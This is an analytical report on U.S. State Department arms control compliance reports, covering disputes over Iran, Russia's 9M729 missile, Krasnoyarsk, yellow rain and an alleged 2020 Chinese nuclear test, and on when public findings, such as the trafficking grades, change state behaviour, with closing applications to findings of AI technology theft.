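The department left out its assessments of Russia's compliance with the INF Treaty and New START. It also replaced detailed entries on several countries' nuclear obligations with a few paragraphs headed "Country Concerns". It kept brief findings that Syria and North Korea had violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but most of the passage on Iran concerned things that Iran might do.

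The U.S. Department of State wrote that Iran had kept the archive of its old weapons programme and kept many of the programme's scientists working together, which raised "serious questions" about whether Iran wanted the option of resuming the work. It said new weapons work "could potentially constitute a violation", as could undeclared nuclear material, if Iran had any. The department did not mention that American intelligence agencies and international inspectors believed Iran had ended its weapons programme in 2003 and was complying with the 2015 deal.

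A congressional aide told Landay and Mohammed that the department was "piling inference upon inference" to create a frightening picture. Several of their sources compared this to the faulty intelligence that the Bush administration used to justify invading Iraq. The former official writing in Just Security pointed out that such language could apply to American allies, some of which could also build a weapon quickly.

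A department spokeswoman replied that the judgment on Iran rested on "careful assessment of all relevant information". There was also a legal argument for discussing the archive, because the United States has long held that the purpose of an activity helps to show whether a country is breaking the treaty's ban on making nuclear weapons. The worry about undeclared material also proved reasonable, since inspectors later reported uranium particles at sites that Iran had not declared. But the department had no such evidence to show in April 2019, so its worry was still a suspicion and not a finding.

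Some of the trouble was simply disorganization. According to Landay and Mohammed, Yleem Poblete, the assistant secretary who oversaw the drafting, was in conflict with her superior, Andrea Thompson. Two sources said Poblete had wanted to include news stories and opinion pieces. A former official said a draft of the public version had contained classified information, and described "a big food fight within the department". The department said it had published what it had to meet the April 15 deadline, and promised a longer version once officials had reviewed what they could declassify.

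The missing Russian entries support disorder as the explanation. Trump was leaving the INF Treaty because of Russia's violation, so the omission removed the official finding that best supported his policy. But disorder does not explain why the report kept the suspicions about Iran and dropped the judgments in Iran's favour. The text is good evidence of slant, though the claim that officials were preparing a case for war rests on anonymous sources' suspicions.

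On May 16, three Democratic House committee chairmen wrote to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo. In their letter, published with the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Schiff, Engel, and Smith Demand Briefing and Documents on Arms Control* (2019), they charged that the classified annex, which they could check themselves, contained dozens of paragraphs that officials had already marked as unclassified. Many were similar to passages in earlier public editions, and the need for a declassification review could not explain why they were missing from the public version. The chairmen argued that the law gave no basis for issuing several public versions of different lengths, and asked for a briefing and documents within a week. The administration had not responded when Just Security published its article.

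The fuller version came out on August 22, 20 days after the United States had formally left the treaty, and restored the finding on Russia's missile (Bugos, 2019, *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*). It also stated that Iran was "not currently undertaking the key nuclear weapons development activities" needed for a bomb, and that the captured archive had revealed no continuing weapons work. The department still suspected that Iran had kept the files for future use. It added that Washington would continue its "maximum pressure campaign" until Iran accepted a comprehensive deal, which is a policy statement rather than a compliance judgment.

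*Sources say Pompeo Aides 'Softened' Iran Report Despite Signals Intelligence* (Rosen 2019) reported the opposite accusation that day. Officials claimed that an earlier draft had described intercepted communications about Iranian attempts to buy items for nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines. The public version mentioned only "concerns". After the dispute in the spring, the department had moved the drafting to another bureau, headed at the time by Ford, who had criticized Obama's 2010 edition.

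Pompeo's aides may have toned down the passage for political reasons, or they may have done it to keep intercepted communications out of a public document. Officials routinely leave such material out because publishing it can show the other side what to protect. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applied without seeing the draft.

### Accusations without public evidence

The 2020 edition was back to full length, with seven pages on Iran's nuclear activities alone. The Federation of American Scientists complained that its evidence was thin, with nuclear testing as the main example. The department wrote that Russia had conducted experiments that released nuclear energy, but that it did not know "how many, if any" of a certain kind Russia had conducted in 2019. It also wrote that it could not "rule out" that China had broken its promise not to test. It referred readers to the classified annex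 for details.

"Cannot rule out" is a weak basis for a public accusation, because a government can rarely rule out a small, hidden experiment in another country. The wording does show some restraint, since a department determined to accuse China could have claimed more. But politicians tend to drop the qualifications. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) suggests that the department's later conclusions about Russian and possibly Chinese tests lay behind Trump's call in 2025 to resume American testing "on an equal basis".

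The February 2026 allegation of a Chinese nuclear test was more specific, but outsiders could not confirm it. Under Secretary DiNanno dated the test to June 22, 2020. A former senior official told CNN that the government had declassified the information, which might explain why the 2025 edition did not mention the test.

The organization that monitors for nuclear tests had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. According to Liang and colleagues, its head said that the data alone could not establish their cause. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. The statement neither confirms nor refutes the American claim.

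The Federation of American Scientists also criticized a new section of three and a half pages on the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, unilateral promises that American and Russian leaders made in 1991 and 1992 to cut short-range nuclear weapons, with no verification. The Federation thought the department had added the section to portray Russia as a habitual cheat. But the section could equally have been overdue. Obama's editions had ignored the promises, even though a State Department advisory board noted in 2012 that Russia was not believed to have kept them all, according to The Washington Times (2013).

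### Findings as a way out of agreements

Critics of the 2020 edition suspected that the administration wanted to find violations because it wanted to leave treaties. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the United States had just decided to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, and seemed unwilling to extend New START. But the same edition found that Russia was complying with New START, and the administration would probably have removed that finding if it had controlled them all. The more plausible charge is that officials used Russian violations of other agreements to argue against New START.

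Reagan had faced the same suspicion. Many of his officials had opposed SALT II before they took office, and in May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer observe the treaty's limits, citing Soviet violations among his reasons. His critics thought the compliance reports had made this decision easier to justify, while his supporters thought it made no sense to observe limits that the other side was breaking.

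Conservatives wanted Reagan to go further. In October 1984 he sent Congress a study by the General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a panel of presidential appointees from outside the government. It covered Soviet conduct from 1958 to 1983 and alleged more than a dozen breaches. The White House did not endorse its methods or conclusions. Reagan's own report that January had been narrower and less certain. The official findings may have been more cautious because the agencies had to agree on a text.

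Seismologists raised a strong technical objection to the finding of a "likely" Soviet breach of the limit on nuclear tests. They argued that the American method overstated the yields because shock waves travel more efficiently through the rock under the main Soviet test site than in Nevada. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the measurements were consistent with the Soviets observing the limit. Reagan's officials could have made this mistake without distorting anything, but their finding supported a policy of resisting further limits on testing.

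Some accusations also held up, which shows that an administration can dislike arms control and still be right about a violation. In the Hudson Institute essay, Ford credits the drafting agency with persistently pursuing the Krasnoyarsk radar in the 1980s. Ford adds that the January 1993 edition warned of an early Iranian nuclear weapons programme and raised concerns about Libya a decade before Libya admitted to having one.

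### Which safeguards worked?

Requiring the intelligence chief's concurrence has had mixed results. It may be why the analysts' dissent over Cuba was published. In 2019, however, intelligence officers objected to the report even though, according to Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, it had the required concurrence. One reason may be that the passage on Iran consisted largely of conditional statements. The statement that undeclared nuclear material "could" be a violation is true whether or not any such material exists, so an intelligence chief who checks only for factual errors has little to correct. Concurrence does little to prevent selective omission unless the chief also insists on what the public version must include.

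The April 15 deadline probably did some harm that year, because the department gave it as the reason for publishing an unfinished text. Just Security pointed out that the law required the department to send the report to Congress by that date, not to post it online.

Because the report comes out every year, reporters and committee staff could compare the 2019 edition with the previous one and see at once that Russia was missing. The chairmen could cite the pages on which Russia had appeared in 2017 and 2018. But such a comparison only shows what officials have removed. It could not help readers in 2012 and 2013, because no public edition had yet mentioned the Russian missile.

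Members of Congress mostly acted when the report was relevant to a dispute they already cared about, such as the vote on New START. In their 2019 letter, the chairmen revealed that unclassified paragraphs had been misplaced in the annex, where only people with access to it could have found them. It is unclear whether the letter sped up the August version, because the department had already promised a longer text in April, a month before the letter.

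Leaks were the fastest check and made the 2019 dispute public within a day of the first posting. They were also one-sided. The people who talked to reporters in April thought the department was too hard on Iran, while those who talked in August thought it was too soft. Anyone could verify the page counts and the missing entries, but not the claims about drafts.

No safeguard inside the government gives the public an independent judgment of the evidence. The Arms Control Association welcomed the return of yearly editions under Obama, but warned in 2013 that any single government's report has "inherent limits on objectivity". It recommended reading the findings alongside outside assessments, such as its own report card, which graded 11 countries, including the United States.

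## Have the findings persuaded rivals and allies?

An accused government usually knows whether a charge is true, so a finding can do little to change its mind, though it may make a denial harder to keep up. Allies mostly don't know, so they have to decide how far to trust Washington's reading of evidence they may not have seen.

Four well-known findings have had very different results. The Soviet Union eventually admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke a treaty. NATO took more than four years to endorse the finding on a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. Outside scientists rejected the evidence for "yellow rain", a supposed Soviet toxin weapon. No independent monitor has been able to confirm the nuclear test that American officials accuse China of conducting in 2020.

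### The radar and the "yellow rain"

Reagan's report of January 1984 contained both the strongest and the weakest of these charges. The strongest concerned the radar at Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites had photographed in 1983. The public case against it was easy to follow. The radar stood hundreds of kilometres inside the country and faced north-east, across a vast stretch of Soviet territory. That made sense for spotting missiles launched from the North Pacific, but was odd for tracking spacecraft, the purpose Moscow claimed. In the 1985 edition, the administration dropped the earlier report's "almost certainly" and called the radar a violation.

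People could follow this argument without trusting a secret source, because the building was too big to hide and could not be turned round. In September 1987 Soviet officials even let three Democratic members of the House of Representatives and a New York Times reporter visit the unfinished site. The electronics were not yet in place, so the visitors could not determine what the radar would do. Some American officials feared it could direct missile defences during a nuclear war, but the visitors doubted that such a lightly built station could do so.

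Moscow responded with its own accusations about American early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. It stopped building the radar in October 1987, and a year later Mikhail Gorbachev offered to turn the site into an international space centre. American negotiators refused to conclude a treaty on long-range missiles unless the radar was demolished. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to take it down. The next month, five years and nine months after the first finding, he told the Soviet parliament that the radar had openly violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

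The reports only partly explain the Soviet admission. Accounts from former Soviet officials suggest that the military chose the inland site to avoid the cost of building in the far north and knew about the legal problem from the start, so Washington was not telling them anything new. But the leadership had changed. Gorbachev wanted arms cuts, and the radar he had inherited was an obstacle. Shevardnadze condemned the invasion of Afghanistan in the same speech, so the admission was part of a wider break with earlier Soviet decisions. The yearly finding probably helped by making it hard for American negotiators to drop the matter. Allies had little to do with the outcome, since only the two superpowers were parties to the treaty.

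The weakest charge was that the Soviets had supplied toxins for attacks in Laos and Cambodia and had used them in Afghanistan. Refugees from Laos described a yellow rain that made people ill. American officials reported finding trichothecenes, poisons made by moulds, in a few samples from the region. Other laboratories could try to reproduce this result, and several did. British government chemists found no such toxins in their samples, and neither did the US Army's own laboratory.

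The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues noticed that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen. In 1983 they proposed that the rain was the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in swarms to defecate, and they later watched such a shower in Thailand. The Soviet Union denied the charge throughout. By 1987 most outside scientists who had studied the evidence rejected it, although a few researchers still think some kind of chemical attack took place. The United States has never formally withdrawn the accusation.

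### Russia's missile and NATO's slow endorsement

NATO governments heard about Russia's 9M729 missile before the public did. In January 2014 Rose Gottemoeller, a State Department official, told them in a closed meeting that the United States was worried about a Russian missile test. The department published its finding that July, but did not name the missile, show a picture of it or say when Russia had tested it.

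Outsiders had no good way to check the findings. Inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, and a missile's range is hard to judge because one that flies 400 kilometres in one test may be able to fly 2,000 in the next.

NATO's statements grew stronger slowly. At a summit in Wales in September 2014, its leaders called on Russia to ensure "full and verifiable compliance" but did not accuse it of a violation. In December 2017 the allies said they had identified a Russian missile system that raised serious concerns. The following July their leaders said that, unless Russia offered a credible answer, a violation was "the most plausible assessment". On December 4, 2018, more than four years after the public finding and almost five after the private briefing, the allies' foreign ministers declared that the 9M729 violated the treaty.

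American officials disclosed more during those years. In the 2017 edition, the State Department listed the kinds of information it had given Russia, including the missile's test history and the names of companies that had worked on it. Christopher Ford, by then at the National Security Council, publicly named the missile late that year. On November 30, 2018, four days before the foreign ministers' declaration, Dan Coats explained how Russia had split its tests between fixed and mobile launchers. Some allies also had their own evidence. That November, the Dutch government told its parliament that its intelligence services could confirm the missile's development.

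The final step also had a political cause. In October 2018 Trump had announced that the United States would leave the treaty. European governments wanted to save it or, failing that, to have Russia take the blame. A joint accusation served both purposes, because Washington gave Russia another 60 days to comply before starting to withdraw. The statements of December 2017 and July 2018 are better evidence of persuasion, since the allies made them after they had learned more but before Trump's announcement.

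Russia never accepted the finding. Its officials first claimed not to know which missile the Americans meant. Once Ford named it, they acknowledged the missile but said its range was only 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's limit. In January 2019 they displayed a launch container for foreign military attachés. American and several allied attachés stayed away, and a container would not have shown them how far the missile could fly. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

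### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

The State Department hinted at Chinese nuclear testing for years before it openly accused China. In the fuller version of the 2019 edition, it wrote that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". But as Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, it did not conclude that China had broken the test ban. On April 15, 2020, the department published a summary of the 2020 edition that again raised concerns about China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied the next day that China remained committed to the test ban treaty, according to Kimball (2020) in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*.

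The alleged test took place about two months later, on June 22, 2020. The Tribune's *China shuns any nuclear commitments for itself* reports that no public edition has mentioned it. In the 2025 edition, the department repeated only that it "remains concerned" about China's and Russia's moratoria, citing older issues and a lack of transparency. Readers of only the public findings would have had no warning of what came next.

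On February 6, 2026, Under Secretary DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-backed negotiating body in Geneva, that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and hidden them by "decoupling", which means setting off a device inside a large underground cavity to weaken the shock waves that reach distant instruments. He gave a date for the testing but presented no data. Liang calls the speech the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the treaty.

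Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary in charge of arms control, gave the data 11 days later in a talk at the Hudson Institute. He described a magnitude 2.75 seismic event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometres away. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". When Yeaw presented the case to the Conference on Disarmament on February 23, he called the event only "a probable explosion". According to AP's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*, his reasons were that the signal looked more like past explosions than past earthquakes and was not typical of mining. The more cautious wording fits the public evidence better.

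Outsiders could examine this evidence at once, which NATO governments could not do with the evidence in 2014. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, including the one in Kazakhstan. On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO (2026) stated that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question. On February 17 it issued its statement about the two very small events, 12 seconds apart, which were too far below its 500-tonne threshold for it to judge their cause.

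In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, Osugi (2026) found it unclear why the organization had not mentioned the two events at first. But the organization's statements do not contradict each other, because the first was about reports of tests in the hundreds of tonnes and the second was about the exact minute that the Americans had since named.

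The two sets of coordinates that the CTBTO published are roughly 60 kilometres apart, and Liang and colleagues note that both lie more than 100 kilometres from the old Chinese test site at Lop Nur. This fits poorly with Yeaw's description of a single explosion at the site, but it does not refute him, because the location is uncertain. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, also detected the signal and warned that nobody could locate its source precisely from the available recordings.

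NORSAR's analysis of the cause was also inconclusive. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so it tends to produce strong compressional waves, while rock slipping in an earthquake tends to produce more shear waves. The June 2020 event had strong compressional waves, as an explosion would, but a natural earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation". Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told Brumfiel that he would not call the evidence strong or conclusive.

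Decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a cavity, makes the American claim plausible but very hard to test. NORSAR estimated that the signal corresponded to 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT, according to Osugi. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies of Sciences study that found a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. China's earlier tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. Multiplying the two ranges gives a true yield of 60 to 600 tonnes, which would fit DiNanno's statement that China was preparing tests in the hundreds of tons. But the calculation assumes that a nuclear device exploded in a cavity, and a small earthquake would also produce a faint signal.

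Other kinds of evidence might distinguish the two. An underground test can leak radioactive particles or gases, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear forces at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, took the claim seriously, partly because such intelligence might exist and partly because China had been digging and building at Lop Nur for years.

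*Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, argues that members of Congress with access to the secret assessments had not disputed them, which suggests that the agencies were confident. This is weak support, because members of Congress rarely check seismic analysis. The paper also cites a 1997 case in which the CIA initially mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test, and it lists innocent explanations for the 2020 event, such as a large conventional explosion.

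PISM also raises the possibility that the Americans misread a permitted experiment. The treaty bans any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small, but it does not define where such a reaction begins. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* describes the "zero-yield" standard as more a political distinction than a technical one in practice. Even a complete set of instruments might therefore not settle whether an experiment close to that threshold was permitted.

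On February 11, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington was inventing pretexts for resuming its own tests. China's ambassador repeated the charge about pretexts in Geneva on February 23. American officials had made this reply easy by linking the accusation to their own testing plans. DiNanno brought up Trump's promise to test "on an equal basis" immediately before he accused China, and Yeaw said that people wondering what "equal" meant should look at China and Russia. However, a motive to exaggerate does not make the accusation false, and Trump's energy secretary had said that the planned American tests would not include nuclear explosions.

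Allied institutes were cautious. PISM wrote in mid-February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge. In *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, the German analysts Rombach and Wirth discuss what it would mean if someone confirmed it. On May 1, France and Britain joined the United States in proposing talks among the five recognized nuclear powers on ways to detect tests "of any yield", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The proposal shows that two allies wanted better ways to detect tests, but not that they endorsed the accusation.

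The accusation may have helped start talks with Beijing. American officials told The Wall Street Journal in September that they had been talking quietly with China about its arsenal and the alleged test, whose yield they now put at 10 tons. CNN then reported that the two sides had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), CNN's source said China had raised the idea first. Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association. On October 8 Yeaw repeated the charge at the UN in a presentation that several diplomats called "confrontational". The next day the association's director, Daryl Kimball, noted in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that nobody had independently confirmed the US accusations.

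The treaty provides for on-site inspections that might have settled the matter, but neither the accuser nor the accused can request one until the treaty enters into force. That requires nine more ratifications, and the United States and China have both signed the treaty but not ratified it. In the meantime, the United States set off conventional explosives underground on September 30 to improve its own ability to detect small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

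### Repetition, evidence or instruments?

Repeating a charge did little by itself to persuade other countries. The State Department has accused Russia of small nuclear tests since 2019. The first compliance report under Biden repeated the charge, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, and it remained contested in late 2026. Reagan's officials repeated the yellow rain charge, but that did not make the samples more convincing. Repetition seems more useful when it comes from different administrations. Obama's officials made the finding on the 9M729 missile and Trump's kept it, so Europeans could not easily dismiss it as one president's policy.

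Accusations have been more persuasive when the accuser shared its evidence. NATO's language hardened as the Americans disclosed more about the missile, and the Krasnoyarsk case was persuasive because so much of it was visible. This is a reason for caution about the Chinese case, where American officials have published a seismic reading but have not said whether anything else supports the charge. Sharing evidence also carries a risk for the accuser, because others may find that it is bad. Foreign and university laboratories could reject the yellow rain charge only because they had samples to test.

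Laboratory tests undermined the yellow rain charge and Dutch intelligence supported the one about the missile, but independent checks like these could only test claims within their range. The CTBTO's network would very probably have recognized a Chinese test of several kilotonnes if it had not been decoupled. It could not do the same for an event this small, so its statements neither confirmed Washington's charge nor cleared Beijing. The seismologists did make the dispute more precise, because both governments now have to argue about a particular signal recorded at a known time.

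An American finding of AI theft would probably resemble the missile case more than the radar case. The best evidence would be in company records and secret intelligence, and no worldwide network monitors for stolen model weights. Allies could examine a developer's account logs if the developer agreed to share them, much as they learned the history of Russia's tests. The logs might persuade them that a theft took place, but allies would probably need intelligence of their own, as the Dutch had, to believe that a government had ordered it.

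None of the accused governments changed course simply because the State Department had published a finding. The one admission came from new leaders who wanted a treaty that the United States would not otherwise conclude, and the one formal endorsement from allies came when the treaty in question was already close to collapse. Because these four disputes were famous and the accused had strong reasons to resist, they cannot show how often a quieter finding leads a government to correct a smaller breach. Researchers have studied that question statistically with other kinds of public reports.

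## When do recurring public reports change what states do?

The State Department's Trafficking in Persons Report, published yearly since 2001, grades governments on their efforts against human trafficking. Countries with bad grades have changed their laws sooner than others. But some political scientists argue that publicly exposing a violation can encourage other states to break the same rule, and that American officials have hidden violations for this reason.

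### The trafficking grades

The report puts governments with the best record in Tier 1 and those with the worst in Tier 3. In 2004 the department added a watch list between Tier 2 and Tier 3. The department judges that countries on the watch list or in Tier 3 have a serious trafficking problem and are not doing enough about it.

The political scientists Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number* (2015), tested whether the reports led countries to make trafficking a crime. Fewer than 10 percent of states had done so when the reports began, and about 70 percent had a decade or so later. The study covered 2000 to 2011 and counted only full bans, meaning laws that covered sex and labour trafficking of men, women and children and set minimum sentences of three to five years. For countries without such a law, they estimated how the chance of passing one in a given year varied with the department's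 treatment of the country. They controlled for civil liberties, the share of women in parliament, how many countries in the region already had a law, and ratification of the UN's trafficking protocol.

A country in the report was 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass a full ban in any given year as a country outside it. The size of the effect depended on the grade:

| Grade | Yearly likelihood of a full ban, compared with a country not in the report |
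|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times (only weak evidence of any effect) |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

Countries also reacted when they first fell onto the watch list or into Tier 3. There was no clear effect after one year, but by the third year the likelihood of a ban had doubled. This delay makes sense, since parliaments take time to change a penal code.

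Countries outside the report may have had less reason to pass a law, which weakens the comparison with them. Until 2009, the department included a country only if it had reliable information on more than about 100 trafficking cases there. But Kelley and Simmons found that UN estimates of each country's trafficking did not predict new laws. Their main results also held when they dropped members of the European Union, the first four years of reports, or countries that always received the top or bottom grade. They acknowledge that such statistics cannot definitively prove cause.

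The difference between Tier 2 and the watch list is more convincing, because both groups were in the report but only the watch-list countries had fallen below the department's threshold. The department could have created this pattern by shaming countries that were about to act anyway. It apparently did so with Jordan, to speed up a long-delayed law, but Kelley and Simmons did not find that it did this generally. The shamed countries tended to be more corrupt and less democratic, which would normally make reform less likely.

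The Tier 1 result is harder to interpret. Kelley and Simmons suggest that governments with good grades passed laws to keep them. But a government that takes trafficking seriously might earn a good grade and pass a law without either causing the other.

### Reputation, outside pressure and penalties

Kelley and Simmons describe several ways a grade could influence a government. Local critics can use it as an argument. In 2004, the Honduran newspaper El Heraldo responded to a Tier 2 grade by calling on the government to improve its policies. A grade can also affect the reputation of the officials responsible. When the United States took Pakistan off the watch list, Pakistan's Interior Ministry issued a press release crediting its minister. Foreign investors, aid agencies and other outsiders may also act on a grade, even if the government that issued it does nothing more.

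American diplomats add to this pressure. Kelley explains in Good Authority, a political science website, that embassy staff work with governments throughout the year and encourage the media and civil society to put pressure on those governments. The statistics therefore measure the combined effect of the report and the diplomacy around it. Publishing grades without the diplomacy might achieve less.

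A Tier 3 country can also lose some American aid and American support for loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, though the United States typically waives these penalties. Kelley and Simmons found that American aid by itself had little effect on trafficking laws, and that being in the report was associated with new laws even in countries that received no American aid. Countries that banned trafficking did not get more aid afterwards. These findings suggest that reputation mattered more than money, although some governments may have feared penalties that the United States seldom imposed.

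### When diplomats overruled the graders

The grades in the State Department's annual human trafficking report were not always honest. A Reuters investigation in August 2015 found that the department's trafficking analysts had disagreed with its diplomats over the grades of 17 countries in that year's report and had lost 14 of the disputes. In a typical year the analysts won more than half.

Malaysia was the most controversial case. In June 2015 Congress had barred the administration from using new trade powers to make deals with Tier 3 countries. Malaysia was in Tier 3, and Barack Obama wanted it in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed 12-country trade agreement. The analysts recommended no change, noting that Malaysian trafficking convictions had fallen from nine to three in a year. The department moved Malaysia up to the watch list anyway. It also took Cuba out of Tier 3 as Cuba and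 the United States reopened their embassies, and rejected the analysts' advice to put China in Tier 3. A department spokesman said that the decisions followed "rigorous analysis", and Sarah Sewall, the under secretary responsible for the report, denied that trade had influenced Malaysia's grade.

Reuters relied largely on unnamed officials, but there is also statistical evidence. In *TIP for Tat*, Harmon, Arnon and Park (2020) trained computer models to predict a country's tier from the wording of its entry. They trained the models first on an early five-year period of reports and then on later ones, and tested each model on the 2013 to 2017 reports. If the department had always graded similar descriptions the same way, models trained on the early reports should have predicted the recent tiers about as well as models trained on the later reports did.

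For the world as a whole, accuracy improved by only about 3 percent as the training period moved forward. For Asian countries, it rose from about 50 percent to about 75 percent, and the change began around 2010, when most of the trade negotiations started. Harmon and colleagues conclude that politics affected the Asian grades. The timing supports this conclusion, but something else in Asia could have changed at the same time. The test also does not show whether the grades became too generous or too harsh, and it would miss any bias in the written entries.

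Attaching penalties to a finding gives an accused country more reason to care about it, but Malaysia's case shows that it also gives diplomats a reason to change the grade. A law that imposed sanctions automatically after a finding of AI theft would create the same temptation whenever a president wanted a trade deal with China.

These distortions do not invalidate the results of Kelley and Simmons, whose data end in 2011. John Miller, who ran the trafficking office from 2002 to 2006, told Reuters that his superiors rarely overruled him. But former officials also said that important partners had sometimes received special treatment throughout the report's history. The measured effect may therefore come mostly from countries that US officials felt free to criticize.

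### When publicity weakens a rule

Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), argue that exposing violations can make other states less willing to obey a rule. States that learn that violations are common may conclude that breaking the rule would not hurt their reputation much. Carnegie and Carson call this the pessimism mechanism, and compare it with tax research showing that people who learn how many others cheat become more likely to cheat. Exposing a violation can also frighten a rival into responding in kind, which they call the threat mechanism. For example, a government that learns that its neighbour is building a nuclear weapon may want one too.

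In their mathematical model, an enforcer such as the United States discovers that state A has secretly broken a rule and must decide whether to tell state B. In a simplified version, B would gain *b* from breaking the rule and values its own compliance at *c*. If *c* is greater than *b*, B complies as long as it believes that A does. But once A has a weapon, B would also gain some security, *d*, from matching it. If *b* + *d* is greater than *c*, B will break the rule when it learns what A has done.

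The enforcer should therefore hide A's violation if it cannot make A stop and B would keep complying only while unaware of the violation. Otherwise it should publicize the violation, because exposure may force A to back down, and telling B carries little risk if B would not follow A's example.

The equations support only the argument about threats. They assume that a state's willingness to comply does not depend on how many others comply, so they leave out the effect of pessimism about whether others will comply. The evidence for that effect comes from the sociological research and from what American officials wrote in private.

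Carnegie and Carson examined 13 cases of secret nuclear weapons work since the late 1960s. The United States hid what it knew in five (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990) and disclosed it in the other eight. The model predicted the American choice every time, though the United States had other sufficient reasons for secrecy in Pakistan's case.

Israel is the clearest example of concealment. By 1969 American officials believed that Israel had a bomb and would not give it up. They feared that Arab states would seek their own weapons or Soviet nuclear protection, and that other countries would refuse to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". South Korea was different because it depended on American loans, military aid and protection.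 When American officials discovered its weapons programme in 1975, they consulted other governments, leaked their worries to newspapers and threatened to withhold support. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976.

The documents are good evidence that officials worried about publicity, but they cannot show how many countries would have sought weapons if the United States had disclosed more. Carnegie and Carson also count a private briefing to another government as publicity, so some of their eight cases of disclosure are quite different from a public finding in the Compliance Report.

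If states know that an enforcer sometimes hides violations, they may suspect cheating even where there is none, and they are no longer reassured when it reports no violations. A legal duty to report every year reduces this problem by limiting the enforcer's discretion. The Compliance Report only partly reduces it, because officials can still move a finding to the classified annex.

### Why governments hold back their evidence

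A government may want to accuse another state without explaining how it found out. In a 2018 draft chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. Publishing intelligence can help prove a violation and organize a response, but it can also reveal which telephone line the government tapped, which site its satellites watch or who its informant is. The target can then change its behaviour.

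During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which helped win support for demanding their removal. But in a March 1963 memo, the CIA complained that American intelligence had revealed so much that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

Companies' information creates a similar problem. When Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of illegally subsidizing its aircraft industry, the Canadian government withheld much of the information that could have helped clear it. Product designs, customer lists and production costs are useful to competitors.

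Evidence of AI theft would often contain both kinds of secret. An intelligence agency might have to reveal an intercepted message to prove that a government ordered a theft. A developer might have to explain how it connected thousands of false accounts to one company, and that explanation would help the next distiller avoid detection. Disclosure does less harm when the thief already knows how the victim caught it, or cannot easily switch to another method.

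In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carnegie and Carson propose that an international organization examine evidence in confidence. They argue that such bodies can act on intelligence that a state would never publish. This could help persuade other governments, but the public would still have to trust the organization's word. States could also choose which violations to report to it.

### From trafficking laws to covert theft

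The trafficking results probably overstate what a public report could do about AI theft. A government with a bad trafficking grade can pass a law, send a copy to the American embassy and ask for a better grade, but one that stops stealing AI technology has nothing comparable to show. If the thefts seem to end after a public finding, American officials may not be able to tell whether the thief has stopped or has only become harder to detect.

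A government would also give up more by ending AI theft than by passing a law against trafficking. Kelley and Simmons point out that trafficking laws can meet real resistance, especially where local officials profit from the trade. But a government can pass such a law and enforce it weakly, whereas keeping a no-theft commitment would mean giving up technology it could otherwise steal.

A state's response also depends on its power and on how repressive its government is. Kelley and Simmons found that more repressive governments were slower to act. Each step down a civil liberties scale reduced the likelihood of passing a trafficking law in a given year by about 13 percent. In *Scorecard Diplomacy and Reputation*, a chapter from a later book, Kelley writes that concern for reputation will not stop China from repressing human rights but does make its dealings with other states harder. It seems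 reasonable to expect that findings of AI theft would likewise strain a state's relations without stopping the theft.

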